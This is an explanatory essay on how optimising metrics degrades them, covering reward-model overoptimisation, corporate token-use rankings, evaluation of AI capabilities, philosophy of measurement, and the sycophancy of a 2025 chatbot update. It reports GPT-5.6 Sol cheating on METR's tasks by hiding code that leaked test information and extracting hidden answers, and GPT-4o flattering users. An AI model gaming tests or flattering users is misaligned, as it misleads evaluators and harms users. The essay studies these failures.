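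The metric is even less reliable for comparing the highest-scoring candidates with each other. The correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all candidates, but only about 0.31 among the roughly one in 60 that score at least 3. These candidates have similar scores, so chance accounts for more of the differences between them. After a long period of optimisation, a developer often wants to know which of several good candidates is best, and a metric that separates good candidates from bad ones can be a weak guide to that.

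### When errors have heavy tails

The result depends on the errors being normal, which makes very large ones almost impossible. Some distributions have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, half of all values lie between −1 and 1, but about 3% are above 10. If the errors followed this distribution and the true values were still normal, the expected values would be:

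| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With Cauchy errors, the expected true value peaks at about 0.75, for scores near 2.5, and then falls towards zero as scores rise. A candidate that scores 10 almost certainly does so because of a huge error, which is rare but far more likely than a true value close to 10. A team that searched hard for the highest score would end up with a nearly average candidate.

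In software tests, most programs might score slightly above or below their true quality, while a few exploit a flaw in the testing code and get full marks for doing nothing. The more programs a developer tries, the more likely the highest-scoring one is to exploit the flaw.

The same contrast appears in more general results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors have thicker power-law tails than the goal, they find a strong form, in which higher scores go with lower true values among the top candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming that the errors are independent of the goal.

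As a safeguard, developers who train a chatbot on a reward model often penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that relaxing this penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, but that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some chatbots can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

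### Over-optimised reward models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise against a reward model before the results got worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and its "gold" scores defined the goal. This model made 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

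They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, the researchers used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is the square root of that divergence and *R* is the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were:

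- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 in the first formula, the gain would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, the distance reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and would fall to zero at *d* = 5. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the constants are.

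The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Until the gold score peaked, a higher proxy score was evidence of better answers, though it exaggerated the improvement, and after that it was evidence of worse answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to the extremal mechanism, because the regressional mechanism alone could not make the gold score fall.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Optimising against larger proxies, or proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. Penalising the language model for moving away from the original did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping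 training early, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

These are old models, and the gold scores came from a model too, so the experiment does not include human judges' mistakes about what is good for them. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, so the problem persisted without an explicit proxy. Correcting for answer length did not solve it and may have made it worse.

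Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *N* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log *N*, *K*)

More optimisation helps while *K* is smaller than log *N*. Once *K* exceeds log *N*, the data provide no further guidance, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore let *K* grow with log *N*, which rises very slowly as the number of comparisons, *N*, increases. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *N*), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

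Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and error-free comparisons, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score. A curve based on log *N* without the square root explained 99.0%, too close to tell which was better, though the square-root curve fitted better for the larger proxies. The theory assumes normally distributed values, and nobody has yet checked the rule with human preferences or with a model that developers train against the proxy.

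### Ranking staff by the tokens they use

Two cases from 2026 show metrics being optimised outside controlled experiments. The first concerns tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of a word. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that in the spring, Silicon Valley executives were promoting high token use as a sign of a high-performing employee. Meta held an internal competition that rewarded high token use. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use $250,000 worth of tokens.

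The metric may have had some value at first. An engineer who uses an AI tool heavily when nobody is counting has probably found work that it does well. Once an employer rewards heavy use, however, anyone can raise their count by giving an agent pointless tasks or using the most expensive model to write emails. High use then no longer distinguishes productive engineers from those who want to look productive. Because AI use costs money, the employer also pays for every increase, whether or not it is useful.

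By July many companies had stopped rewarding high token usage, which Hassan El Mghari, a software developer, attributed to the bills. A consultant at Bain & Company told the reporter that her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month.

This is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than it looks. The article describes rising costs without a similar rise in productivity, but it gives no productivity measurements from before and after the rewards began. Companies may have changed course because the bills were too high, even if much of the work was useful. Several people on both sides also had commercial interests, including Huang, whose company profits from heavy use, and the head of Microsoft, who criticised the trend while promoting his own company's approach.

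### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The second case is better documented. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR's main metric is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures it with a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

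GPT-5.6 Sol often got its marks without doing the task as intended. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It adds that the prompts in that software may also affect how often a model cheats.

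The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It says that excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

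To choose between the estimates, METR would need to know what the model would have done without the shortcuts. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would not have solved those tasks honestly, and excluding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample. METR cannot check either assumption from a record of what the model did. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge the model's capabilities.

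The scores are still some evidence that the model can often complete tasks that take a person a few hours. Even under the harshest of the three treatments, which counts every detected cheating attempt as a failure, the interval starts at five hours. But this reading assumes that METR caught nearly all of the cheating. METR also did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

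Gao and colleagues had left this kind of manipulation out of their experiments because their models were too weak for it. The pressure on METR's metric came from the model being tested, and it did not require anyone to have made the metric a target. METR did not want to raise the score, and its post does not claim that OpenAI trained the model on these tasks. METR still has this difficulty, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

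### How far moderate optimisation is safe

Defenders of metrics can accept all of this and still reject the popular version of Goodhart's law. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have had a much better model than one who refused to optimise at all. In the simplest case with normal errors, more selection always helps. In Chou's estimates for Netflix, launching changes based on clicks also earned more plays than relying on plays alone.

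This reply is convincing but incomplete. A metric that exaggerates an improvement can still lead people to the better option, but they have to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score for every answer. A company that sees only the proxy would see its score rise smoothly past the peak. It would have to measure the goal from time to time, or assume that its curve resembles somebody else's. Aouad and colleagues' rule roughly indicates how the stopping point should move as data accumulate, but not where it lies for a particular product, and it does not protect against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

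### What the remedies assume

A team can keep some of a metric's value as evidence by holding a second metric back from the selection. Suppose the team chooses a candidate for its score of 3 on the first metric, then measures it with a second metric whose errors are equally large but independent. The expected second score is 1.5, the same as the candidate's expected value, because the selection inflated only the first score.

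This works only if the two metrics' errors are independent. If they correlate at 0.5, the expected second score is 2.25, and the team would still overestimate the candidate by half. Two language models used as judges, for example, may both overrate long or confident answers. The second metric must also stay out of the optimisation. OpenAI lost some of this protection in 2025 when it used thumbs-up ratings both to train models and to check new versions, and a coding benchmark provides less protection when its problems appear in training data. Even a team that never trains on the second metric will make it less reliable by repeatedly using it to choose between finalists.

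Guardrail metrics require a different assumption, that somebody has foreseen how the main metric could go wrong. The support firm could block any version of its assistant that increases repeat contacts within a week, but this guardrail would miss customers who give up for good. Each guardrail can also become a target, since a team that must keep repeat contacts down might make it harder to open a second chat.

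An audit measures the goal itself on a sample of cases. The cases must be chosen at random, the auditor must be able to recognise success, and the system must behave the same whether or not it is being checked. If 1% of an agent's passes are fraudulent, a random audit of 100 passes has a 63% chance of including at least one fraudulent pass, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. But an auditor who checks only whether the final program passes its tests will miss an agent that copied the answer, so the auditor must also examine how the agent got its result. Audits are expensive for the same reasons that led the developer to use a proxy.

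Finally, a developer can replace the metric before it wears out. Some companies collect fresh human judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by:

β*d* log *k*

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the benefit of each extra round shrinks. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. New rounds also do not remove the regressional part of the problem, because each new reward model has its own errors.

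Replacing a metric also makes results hard to compare over time. If the support firm changes its definition of a closed chat every six months, the assistant's developers have less time to learn how to exploit each definition, but nobody can compare this year's rate with last year's. The firm could calculate both the old and new versions for a while and use the overlap to link them, though during that time it would still be relying on a metric it had replaced out of distrust.

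## The view that some goals cannot be captured in a metric

Some philosophers think any metric for wellbeing, good advice or ethical behaviour will leave out much of what people mean by these words, even if its designers are careful and nobody tries to raise the score. They therefore doubt that a firm can find a better metric for these goals when the old one stops working. The opposite extreme is the view that a number cannot leave anything out.

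### Operationalism

In 1927 the American physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He was mainly thinking of measuring procedures. On this view, which philosophers call operationalism, the length of a table is what people find when they lay a ruler along it. If this view is right, a metric and its goal cannot differ. The invented support firm could say that solving a customer's problem means closing the chat without a human. The assistant would then have solved 600 problems in 1,000 chats, and the 120 customers who left without a solution would not count against it.

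The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the view to Bridgman's work as a physicist. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and had to devise new ways to measure them because every existing gauge failed. He also admired Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Einstein pointed out that saying two distant events happen at the same time has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to check, though physicists had assumed they knew what it meant.

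Bridgman accepted that, strictly speaking, people use two concepts of length when they measure the distance to a goalpost with a tape and the distance to the moon by timing light. He allowed one name for both only if the methods agree wherever people can use both. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply without end, and that scientists could no longer connect them in a simple system of laws. Likewise, on Bridgman's view, if the support firm first treated a chat as closed after one day without a reply and later after two, it would have changed its goal, and neither rule could be a better measure of solved problems than the other.

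Donald Gillies, another philosopher, objected more simply that if the measuring method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it works. But people do ask whether exams and thermometers work, and sometimes find that they don't.

Most philosophers had rejected operationalism by the middle of the twentieth century. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when people took it out of context, and he later compared the doctrine to a Frankenstein that had got away from him. A more modest practice survived in psychology. Edward Tolman measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Later psychologists treated such definitions as provisional tools.

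Bridgman's warning about applying concepts to new situations is also still useful. "Helpful" has a fairly clear meaning for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But when an agent works unattended for a day, someone has to decide whether stopping to ask permission counts as helpful, because the old metric does not cover that case.

### How people learned to trust thermometers

Rejecting operationalism restores the gap between metric and goal, but leaves the puzzle of how to measure it. Bridgman noticed that physicists use clocks to establish the laws of physics and rely on those laws to explain why clocks tick regularly. Chang (2019), in *Notes to Operationalism*, quotes him on a similar "vicious circle", in which very short time intervals have meaning only through the equations of electrodynamics, and physicists can test those equations only by measuring times and distances.

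The same circularity arises whenever people know a quantity only through measures of it. The support firm can check its closing rate with follow-up calls, but the customers' answers are also a measure. Some customers will say everything is fine to end the call. Checking the calls would take another measure, which would also need checking.

Physicists faced this problem with temperature, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They began with the feeling of hot and cold. Early instruments mostly agreed with that feeling, and physicists then began to use them to correct it. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives one reading, which is a reason to trust it over the hands.

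Investigators next looked for events that always happened at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water. Boiling turned out to be less steady than they had hoped, because it varied with air pressure and with the vessel, so they had to improve this standard as well. They could then mark an instrument 0 at one point and 100 at the other and divide the distance evenly. But thermometers containing different liquids disagreed in between, by roughly these amounts:

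| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid gave the correct temperature, an investigator would have to know which one expands evenly as it gets hotter, and that requires a thermometer that already works.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. These results were a good reason to stop relying on mercury for precise work at high temperatures, though they did not prove that air thermometers were right, since instruments can share an error. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory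 of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, which allowed physicists to correct even the air thermometer.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to find where the first was wrong. The lack of a perfect standard therefore doesn't show that something is unmeasurable, since temperature had no such standard for more than two centuries.

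### Wellbeing and good advice

Research on wellbeing has some of the same features. People agree about many extreme cases, for example that someone in constant severe pain would be better off without it. Researchers also have several ways to measure wellbeing, including questions about life satisfaction, reports of mood during the day and the opinions of friends.

Wellbeing researchers have no fixed point, like the temperature of melting ice, against which to calibrate their scales. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and someone who adapts to an illness may give the same score as before while using a different standard. Wellbeing instruments may also disagree because they measure different things. Thermometers disagreed too, but physicists had grounds for thinking that mercury and alcohol responded to one quantity, and their later theory supported this. If the parent of a newborn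 reports high life satisfaction and low mood, both reports could be accurate, because satisfaction and mood may be different parts of wellbeing. Combining them into one number requires deciding how much each matters, which measurement cannot settle.

Whether advice allows this kind of progress depends on its subject. An adviser can check which way of repaying a loan is cheapest by calculating the interest. A person who asks whether to leave a marriage will see only one of the two futures, and may judge it by values that the decision has changed. Averaging over thousands of similar cases would help with the missing future, but not with the change in values.

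### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. One is a philosopher and the other an AI researcher. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct answers.
2. A benchmark of ethics therefore needs moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks.
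3. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist.
4. So developers are not entitled to assume that a benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident. Players choose, for instance, between passengers and pedestrians or between the young and the old. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average player's. But the answers record what people say they prefer, and it does not follow that a car ought to act that way. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed answer. In one case, a bystander can pull a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge. Most people would pull the switch but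 not push, and philosophers compare the cases to find out which features matter.

A company also has a commercial interest in which answers count as correct. If the right choice were sometimes to sacrifice the passenger, buyers might still prefer a car that always protects them.

The weakest premise is that a benchmark of ethics needs facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. A spelling test has correct answers even though spelling is a convention. Similarly, a hospital could write down its rules on consent and test whether an assistant follows them without taking a position on the nature of morality. LaCroix and Luccioni would not object, since they recommend that developers say a model aligns with stated values in a stated context. The hospital's test would support a claim of that form, but not the claim that the assistant is ethical. The argument therefore mainly limits what developers can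 conclude from such benchmarks.

Their conclusion that an ethics benchmark is impossible is also too strong, because it rests on premises about an unsettled question. They argue that even if moral facts exist, no test could include every situation a system will meet, and rare situations can be the most harmful. This seriously limits claims that a system achieves its goal. A system that passes all 3,000 randomly chosen tests could still fail in 0.1% of such cases, or 1,000 times a day if it makes a million decisions daily. This estimate does not cover kinds of situations that nobody thought to include in the tests.

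But tests of driving or medical skill have the same limit, and people still learn from them. An ethics test can also be more convincing when a system fails than when it passes. If an assistant helps a user torture someone for fun, it has done wrong on nearly every moral theory, whereas refusing shows only that it avoided one obvious wrong.

### Value capture

Other sceptics worry more about how a metric affects the people who use it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that when people with rich values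 meet a simplified, usually numerical version of those values, "the simplified version takes over."

Nguyen's best-documented case comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* published rankings, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to a local community, which made them think about what they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want only the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools gave up missions that did not help their ranking. Nguyen thinks the schools may only have been responding to incentives, but that many students had changed what they cared about.

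Using a metric is not enough for value capture. A woman who counts steps for three months, asks herself whether her body feels better, and drops the target if it doesn't is still in charge of it. Capture happens when the number governs her decisions without any such check. Nguyen's argument that this is usually costly has three premises:

1. People do better when they adjust their values in light of how their own lives go.
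2. Large institutions need metrics that mean the same thing everywhere, so individuals cannot adjust them.
3. A person who has been captured by a metric acts on it exactly as the institution supplies it.
4. So that person loses a way of making their life go better.

The hide, an old English unit of land, illustrates the second premise. It was the area needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Someone who received a hide knew it would feed a household, but only local people could say how big it was. A distant government could manage acres much more easily, although an acre might be rich farmland or bare rock. School grades involve a similar trade-off. A teacher's comments can address what a future nurse or lawyer needs from a course, but an admissions office cannot sort thousands of comments in a spreadsheet.

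That premise has exceptions. In goal attainment scaling, a method from the 1960s, a patient and a clinician agree on the patient's goals and write down what success would look like. They later score each result from −2 to +2, with 0 for the expected outcome. One patient can aim to walk to the shops and another to sleep through the night, and the clinic can still average their scores. However, the average also rises if people set easier goals, so it is a poor basis for comparing clinics. This is the trade-off Nguyen describes between fit and comparability.

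The first premise is the most open to doubt. Nguyen supports it with his experience of rock climbing. Trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale made him miserable, and he began to enjoy the sport when he aimed for elegant, controlled movement instead. But feelings can mislead. Someone who gives up running after an unpleasant first week has also adjusted their values in light of experience, and many people buy a Fitbit because their own judgement leads them to exercise too little. The premise is more plausible for pastimes and careers, where enjoyment is much of the point, than for goals such as avoiding heart disease, where feedback may take decades to arrive.

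Nguyen accepts that shared, precise targets are worth their drawbacks for some collective projects, including cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, so he doesn't claim that value capture is always a mistake. He objects to letting such targets spread into parts of life where people gain little by all wanting the same thing.

Value capture also makes it harder to validate a metric in the usual way, by asking people whether they got what they wanted. Nguyen describes academics who still say they value understanding but judge each of their papers by its citations. If a company asked them whether its writing assistant had improved their work, their answers would agree well with citation counts, because they would have based their answers on those counts. The company would mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. It could get better evidence by asking people who have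 not seen their citation counts, or by having other scholars read the papers without knowing the counts.

### Surrogation

Accounting researchers have run experiments on a similar effect called surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to keep customers satisfied comes to treat the satisfaction survey score as satisfaction itself.

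Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. They compared managers paid on a single measure of a strategic goal with managers paid on several measures of the same goal. Surrogation was stronger among those paid on a single measure, who tended to choose whatever raised it, even when another choice would have served the strategy better.

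The managers' pay depended on the measure, but the tendency persisted after the researchers removed that incentive, and even when they changed it so that maximising the measure cost the managers money. This is the most important finding for the sceptics' case, because greed alone would not account for it. Choi and colleagues explain the behaviour by attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the switch.

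Later experiments suggest what makes surrogation more or less likely. The same three researchers found in 2013 that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy, but not if they had only taken part in the discussion. Jeremiah Bentley reported in 2019 that letting people explain their decisions in words also reduced surrogation. In 2021 Paul Black and three colleagues found that managers could surrogate on a measure merely because they had seen it, even after being told that it mattered no more than the others.

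Some executives want surrogation, in which people treat a measure as if it were the strategy. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and two colleagues found that senior staff designed dashboards to encourage it among their subordinates. A follow-up survey linked well-tailored dashboards to better performance, though the managers judged that performance themselves. Surrogation does little damage while the measure and the strategy agree. It becomes dangerous when they diverge, because the people who work with the measure every day are best placed to notice, and surrogation makes them less likely to look.

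### Expert judgement against statistical rules

Even if metrics leave a lot out, a large body of research counts against trusting experienced people's judgment instead. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgment with fixed statistical rules for predicting outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The clinicians hardly ever predicted better than the rules.

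William Grove and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%, and the two did about equally well in the rest. The rules also did better than experienced experts, and the experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. One likely reason is that a rule gives the same weight to the same facts every time, whereas people are inconsistent and can give too much weight to a vivid detail.

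Meehl recognised that experts can sometimes predict better than a rule. A rule may predict, correctly in most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can do better. Experts have an advantage when they know something unusual that the rule leaves out, but they lose it if they treat too many cases as exceptions. Their record with AI is also mixed. Expert testers rightly sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, but experienced developers have misjudged how much AI tools speed up their own work.

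The comparisons are limited because overall accuracy weights every error equally. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Declaring everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time. A doctor who finds 45 of the 50 but wrongly diagnoses 95 healthy people is right only 90% of the time, yet most patients would prefer the doctor.

A deeper limit is that each of these studies began with an outcome somebody had already chosen. The research shows that rules predict recorded outcomes well, not that those outcomes were worth predicting. The American health systems' algorithm could have forecast costs better than any doctor and still have sent extra help to the wrong patients. Experts can also score badly because they were pursuing a different goal. If researchers judge university admissions tutors by their students' first-year grades, a tutor who was looking for original thinkers will appear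 to have made mistakes.

Any expert who is outperformed by a rule can give this reply, so it needs evidence. If an expert claims to recognise good advice or real wellbeing when no metric can, someone has to show that the expert's judgements track the goal, just as someone has to show that a metric does. Regnault's test applies here too. If several experienced advisers read the same conversations separately and disagree about which advice was good, at least some of them are not reliable judges of it. If they agree, they may still share a bias, as two thermometers may share an error.

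Meehl's distinction between collecting information and combining it suggests a way to use both human judgment and a fixed rule. Experienced staff at the support firm could read 200 closed chats and judge whether each problem was solved, which a computer may do badly. The firm could then combine their verdicts using a rule it chose in advance, instead of asking the staff for an overall impression of the assistant. It would still have to tell them beforehand what counts as a solved problem.

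## Does user approval show that users are better off?

A developer who cannot define good advice can let users judge it. Many companies do this by counting thumbs-up ratings, asking users which of two answers they prefer, or recording how often they come back. Defenders argue that users are the best judges of what helps them, because they know their own circumstances and live with the results. Critics reply that people approve of some things that harm them, and often rate advice before anyone could know whether it was good. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to confront their boss can rate the answer immediately, but may not find out for months whether the confrontation was a mistake.

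### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It had some reason to expect this to help, since in its experience a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed the model's memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

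The combined update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. The company released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its early diagnosis was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

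Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that people in the A/B test had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, so a second measure of approval agreed with the first. The journalists also report that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never formally objected, but the journalists' account makes the decision to release the model look less like an oversight.

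### Why the A/B test could not show the fault

An A/B test can catch a fault that lowers the metric. Flattery raises approval, so a test that counts approval records it as an improvement. In this invented example, 1,000 people try each version of an advice chatbot:

| | Old version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Advice helped | 600 users, 540 approve (90%) | 540 users, 486 approve (90%) |
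| Advice did not help | 400 users, 160 approve (40%) | 460 users, 276 approve (60%) |
| All users | 1,000 users, 700 approve (70%) | 1,000 users, 762 approve (76%) |

Approval rises by 6 percentage points, but 60 fewer people get useful advice. A larger test would not reveal the problem, because the company sees only the approval figures in the bottom row, and the rise there is already too large to attribute to chance.

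To find the fault, the company would have to measure flattery without relying on the person being flattered. A tester could give the model an opinion, give it the opposite opinion in a fresh chat, and see whether it agrees with both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### What OpenAI changed

Besides planning tests for flattery, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

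The immediate remedy was only partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Its claim that the restored model was "more balanced" is therefore evidence only of improvement over the withdrawn update, and doesn't show that the model was balanced enough.

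GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusions. Stanford University psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users approved less of the model that clinicians considered an improvement, complaining that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message included the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

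Later evidence on flattery in ChatGPT is mostly anecdotal. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told the chatbot that social media had made people happier, then, in a new chat, that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first claim and replied "Broadly, yes" to the second, with qualifications both times. This could be slight flattery, or the second claim could have better support. One trial of each prompt is too few to tell which, and the Reddit users the journalist quotes disagree about whether the problem has gone away.

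Reducing flattery does not seem technically difficult. In a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Lee doubts that people want a chatbot set up this way.

### Experiments with flattering assistants

The GPT-4o case shows that approval can rise when a model gets worse, but OpenAI published no measurements of what happened to users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both approval and some of its consequences in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they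 behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the person asking was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined a conflict in which the Reddit forum had judged that they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how average ratings after flattery differed from those after criticism.

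| | First experiment (imagined) | Second experiment (imagined) | Third experiment (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Many participants described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest", so a company could not have found the problem by asking users whether the advice was fair.

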